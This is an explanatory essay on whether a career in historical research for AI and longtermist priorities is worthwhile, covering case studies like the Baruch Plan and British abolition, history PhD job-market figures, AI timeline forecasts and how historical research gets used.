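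A wide range of possibilities doesn't tell anyone which to work towards, however, and people can use the same case to support different proposals. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, pairs the failed Baruch Plan with the later SALT treaties, in which the two superpowers agreed to limit some of their weapons. It concludes that AI agreements should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) looks instead to the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957, and suggests that targeted, partial rules may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Both readings are reasonable, but they rely on different events that followed the Baruch Plan's failure. Comparing many attempts at control would be a better way to choose between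 them. Zaidi and Dafoe mention aviation, chemical and biological weapons, and telecommunications as other possible cases.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

Longtermists also look to history to learn whether people can deliberately change a society's values, and how long such changes last. Their main example is the British campaign against the slave trade. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) examines how MacAskill's 2022 book uses the campaign as both a case study and a model for longtermism. For most of the eighteenth century, the few Britons who thought about the slave trade believed it could not be changed. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it, and the movement spread faster than anyone could have predicted.

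MacAskill quotes Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, several times. In Asterisk's *Making sense of moral change*, Brown explains that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the political and moral climate in which the campaign against the slave trade could begin. Opposing the trade was one way for Britons to recover "moral capital", the phrase Brown uses as his book's title. 80,000 Hours reports that Brown has found no convincing argument that abolition was bound to happen, and adds that if he is right, it "isn't so far-fetched" to imagine slavery still being widespread in 2023.

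Longtermists infer that values that now seem obvious could have turned out differently. If so, today's values may also be open to change, and a campaign that shifts them could affect people for centuries.

Brown's book, though, is about why the movement began in the late 1780s and not earlier. It may give good evidence that the timing depended on a particular war, but that is much weaker evidence that abolition might never have happened. Historians can't check this against independent cases, because abolition spread around the world in a single connected wave.

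Even if Brown is right, campaigners can't necessarily control an outcome that could have gone either way. The London group did not cause the American Revolution, but it could organize when an opportunity came, much as Open Philanthropy's case studies of philanthropy had suggested.

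## Whether the career is practicable and its results get used

Most of the people whose work on AI and history is described in the previous two sections are economists, political scientists or self-taught researchers, and few have jobs in history departments. 80,000 Hours nevertheless expects most people on the historian path to aim for an academic career in history. It warns that universities have too few positions for the number of PhD graduates, and that a humanities PhD offers weak backup options. It thinks people with quantitative skills would take less risk by studying history as economists. It also expects some openings for independent researchers, and at foundations or effective altruism organizations, but says these will be hard to get.

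### Academic jobs in history and economics

American figures support the warning. The American Historical Association (AHA, 2026) counted 425 positions on its job board in the 2024–25 academic year, the fewest since the pandemic. Only 213 were tenured or tenure-track, 20% fewer than the year before. American universities awarded 755 history doctorates in 2024, according to NCSES, the federal agency that surveys new PhDs (*Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status*). That makes about 3.5 new PhDs for each tenured or tenure-track job, before counting earlier graduates who are still looking. The ratio is rough because historians also find work in other departments, such as area studies.

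Universities awarded 1,108 history doctorates in 2014. The number has fallen since, which should have eased competition for jobs, but the number of people teaching history in American colleges also fell, by 16% between 2015 and 2024. History News Network reports that of the 1,799 people who earned history PhDs in 2019 and 2020, the American Historical Association could find only 175 in full-time faculty jobs in the field. The true number may be higher, but the figure is still discouraging.

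Tenure-track openings have fallen most steeply in world or global history, the speciality closest to the historian path. They dropped from 87 in 2021–22 to 13 in 2024–25, while openings in US and North American history fell only from 93 to 84. Someone who wants to study long-run history may first have to get hired as an expert on one country.

Doctoral training has a similar problem. *History*, Effective Thesis' guide for students who want their research to do good, recommends looking for patterns across many events to see whether a lesson from one case holds in others. It also recommends summarizing existing research for decision makers, which it describes as fairly neglected. But it warns that a thesis will probably have to cover something narrower, such as a single event. A student could still pick an event that other researchers need studied. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, studied only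 one attempt to control a dangerous technology, and a good thesis on early efforts to control aviation or chemical weapons could supply another case.

To show how much safer economics is, the table compares people who earned doctorates in the United States in 2024. The ages and years of study come from NCSES's *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field* and *Social sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*. The job figures are percentages of all new PhDs in each field, calculated from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate*.

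| | History | Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Median years since starting the doctoral programme | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Median years since starting graduate school | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Median age | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Had a definite job or postdoctoral position | 59% | 76% |
| Had an academic job in the US, excluding postdocs | 24% | 21% |
| Had a job in US industry | 3% | 13% |

Economists were no more likely than historians to be starting an academic job in the United States. Their advantage was that more of them had other jobs to go to, which is what 80,000 Hours means by backup options. The economics route is good preparation for studying long-run growth, but less so for working out why Truman chose Baruch or why the campaign against the slave trade began when it did.

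### Jobs outside universities

In 2020, 80,000 Hours suggested the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research groups in Oxford, as "non-traditional" academic homes for historians. Both have since shut down, as 80,000 Hours' April 2026 review *Macrostrategy research* acknowledges. That review covers a related career, researching which large problems and opportunities humanity faces and how to rank them. By July 2026, the historian review had dropped the Future of Humanity Institute but still recommended the Global Priorities Institute.

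Macrostrategy research is probably the closest thing to a replacement. 80,000 Hours investigated it in depth and thinks it could easily be a top option for people who suit it. The employers it lists include Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, and some teams at Coefficient Giving. There are few jobs, and probably only dozens of people work full-time on the AI-related questions. Outside universities, employers rarely require particular qualifications. 80,000 Hours lists history as a useful background, along with subjects such as philosophy, economics and physics, but says that skill at tackling vague, unfamiliar questions matters far more. Applicants who want to work on AI also need to understand it well.

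The same review says there is "not much historical precedent to draw on" in predicting how AI will develop and change the world. That claim is in tension with the fact that 80,000 Hours also recommends studying history to learn what the future may hold. Benjamin Todd, one of its co-founders, has compared the arrival of advanced AI to the Industrial Revolution happening ten times faster.

Both views can be right about different things. History has many examples of companies adopting a new technology slowly and of governments mistrusting each other over a new weapon, but none of machines that can take over research itself, so comparisons with electricity and steam are weakest there. Knowing about past upheavals will therefore help a history graduate with only some of the questions that macrostrategy employers care about. Experience of weighing poor evidence and writing clearly about it should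 help with more of them.

### Is there time for a doctorate?

A student who starts a history PhD in autumn 2027 and takes the median seven years will finish in 2034, by which time AI may already have transformed society.

Todd takes that possibility seriously. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in May 2026, he said that many of the people with the best records of forecasting AI had told him there was perhaps a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Automated research could speed up AI progress enough to change every industry quickly.

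Todd still doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date. He describes three scenarios, ranging from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and advises people to weigh the urgency against the stage of their career. A senior official can use existing influence immediately, while a new graduate has little and so has more reason to spend time on training. But Todd also says people with no background in AI can move into AI-related policy, communications or operations work within a couple of months, which for many history graduates is the realistic alternative to a PhD.

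In January 2026, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* made a more detailed case for taking later dates seriously. It separates the probability of each date from "leverage", meaning how much good someone could do if that date turned out to be right. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Forethought thinks people trying to stop AI systems from seizing control probably have the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Those who can do the work themselves have the most leverage at the short end of that range. Other people want to improve the future if humans stay in control, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to take power. They probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away, partly because humanity is then more likely to have avoided an AI takeover.

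Much of what 80,000 Hours wants historians to study, such as moral progress and social movements, is more relevant to that second kind of work. Longer timelines also give researchers more time to improve their understanding of the problem before the critical period. This favours the historian path, but Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note, and the paper deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. A historian might have great leverage if AI arrives in 2045 and still be wrong to plan for that date if it is improbable enough.

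The philosopher Toby Ord doesn't think anyone should plan around a single date for transformative AI. In *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026), his median estimate is 2038, with about a one in five chance of arrival within five years and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He lists a PhD among the slow projects that can be very valuable if there turns out to be time. He had doubts about starting *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AI might arrive too soon, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done.

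Ord's estimate implies that the student who finishes in 2034 will probably finish before AI transforms society, while Clark's implies that AI will probably have been automating AI research for more than five years by then. These are different milestones, and automating AI research need not transform society at once, but the forecasts are still far apart.

Suppose the student thinks there is a 40% chance that the PhD will come too late to be useful. To break even, the PhD would have to make the student's later work about 1.7 times as valuable as it would otherwise be. The true requirement is higher, because the student could have spent those seven years doing something useful.

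An academic career in history normally requires a PhD, but the organizations most likely to use history in decisions about AI usually don't require one, so the time it takes is harder to justify for work there. An economics PhD takes only about a year less, so it doesn't solve this problem.

People can also try the research before committing to it. Garfinkel and Aird both tried it without being historians. 80,000 Hours suggests that anyone curious about macrostrategy pick a question and spend 10 or 20 hours on it.

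### What AI may leave for historians to do

A student who does have time for a PhD must consider what AI will be able to do by the time they finish. Todd argues that automating part of a job often raises employment and wages at first. He gives the example of radiologists, who are more numerous than before. AI is good at reading scans, but that takes up only about a third of their time. Something similar could happen in history if AI takes over transcribing and searching documents. Historians could then read far more sources, which would especially help those comparing events across several countries or centuries.

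The comparison with radiologists has a weakness. Hospitals pay for scans whether or not the work gets cheaper, but universities hire historians largely to teach, and a historian who can read ten times as many documents doesn't attract ten times as many students. AI could therefore make historical research much more productive without creating more jobs in it.

AI may also compete directly with historians in summarizing existing research for decision-makers. This is the work that Effective Thesis considers neglected. It needs no access to archives, but it does require judgment about which sources to trust. A model that summarized the literature on ancient growth uncritically could easily repeat McEvedy and Jones's population figures and omit the fact most useful to a forecaster, which is that many of them are guesses.

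80,000 Hours says better AI tools might make macrostrategy questions easier to answer over time, but thinks it unwise to count on AI automating such research soon, because AI improves so unevenly. It would be just as unwise to start a seven-year course on the assumption that no model will be able to judge which findings matter by the end of it. Some historical work should take longer to automate, because many useful records are on paper or in closed archives, and somebody has to get permission to see them or persuade the people involved to talk, as Soskis did when he interviewed people about the Affordable Care Act.

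### Who uses the results

Even excellent research does the kind of good 80,000 Hours has in mind only if it affects what people do. A historian asked other people interested in effective altruism which historical research had guided action, and they mostly answered with suggestions for future work. One person questioned whether historical research made sense as a category, since people tend to call research on the past "economics" once it uses GDP figures.

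Another commenter defined the historian's job more narrowly, as working out what happened and explaining why accounts of it disagree, using whatever evidence survives. The commenter would be "kind of shocked" if such research guided action directly, but thought it could be valuable as evidence for other researchers to build on. For instance, a historian might record the important details of past near-collapses, and someone else could use them to estimate the risk of another. The questioner liked this answer, but added that much academic history is close work on sources. In their view, some of that work is necessary groundwork, but some results from pressure to specialize and has little value for this purpose.

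MacAskill's use of Brown's research on abolition fits this description. It brought the research to general readers, some of whom may have changed their plans as a result. Historians can have influence this way without advising anyone, but they have little control over how others use their work or how much others read into it.

Aird suggested that such research might be valuable mainly for producing "resident experts", whom decision makers could consult about a particular choice even if few of them had read the research. Aird was replying to a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements for lessons about helping animals, who worried that its case studies were so deep and rigorous that few people read them. An expert can answer the question a funder actually has, and can object when someone draws too much from a case. But one person knows only a few subjects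 well, and an authority on abolition may be little help with arms control. GiveWell's arrangement with the Urban Institute, which pays for one study at a time, lets a funder choose a different specialist for each question.

Clear cases of historical work changing a decision are harder to find than ways it might. Open Philanthropy's account of what it learned from its case studies is the best example so far, but it names no grant that changed. 80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy research with drawing attention to the welfare of AI systems, the interests of future generations and the suffering of wild animals, but none of the researchers it names for this is a historian.

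It also gives two examples of speculative ideas reaching governments. After *The Precipice* came out, the UN Secretary-General's office invited Ord to advise it on threats to humanity's survival. He then contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation and for new international institutions to deal with such threats. So a book about the very long term can give its author access to people in power, though the report's recommendations are not yet decisions.

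The second example is Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted imminent worldwide famine. President Nixon later signed a law creating a commission on population growth. In many Indian states, people had to be sterilized to obtain water, electricity or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours now considers the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

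These policies came after the book, but that doesn't show that the book caused them. To find out, we would have to ask what those governments would have done without it, as Soskis asked about philanthropists. But if the book had anything like the influence that 80,000 Hours suggests, a vivid and mistaken forecast influenced governments more than any of the careful historical research described here. Research on one of Aird's topics, how often past predictions of doom came true, would give officials a way to check the next such forecast before acting on it.
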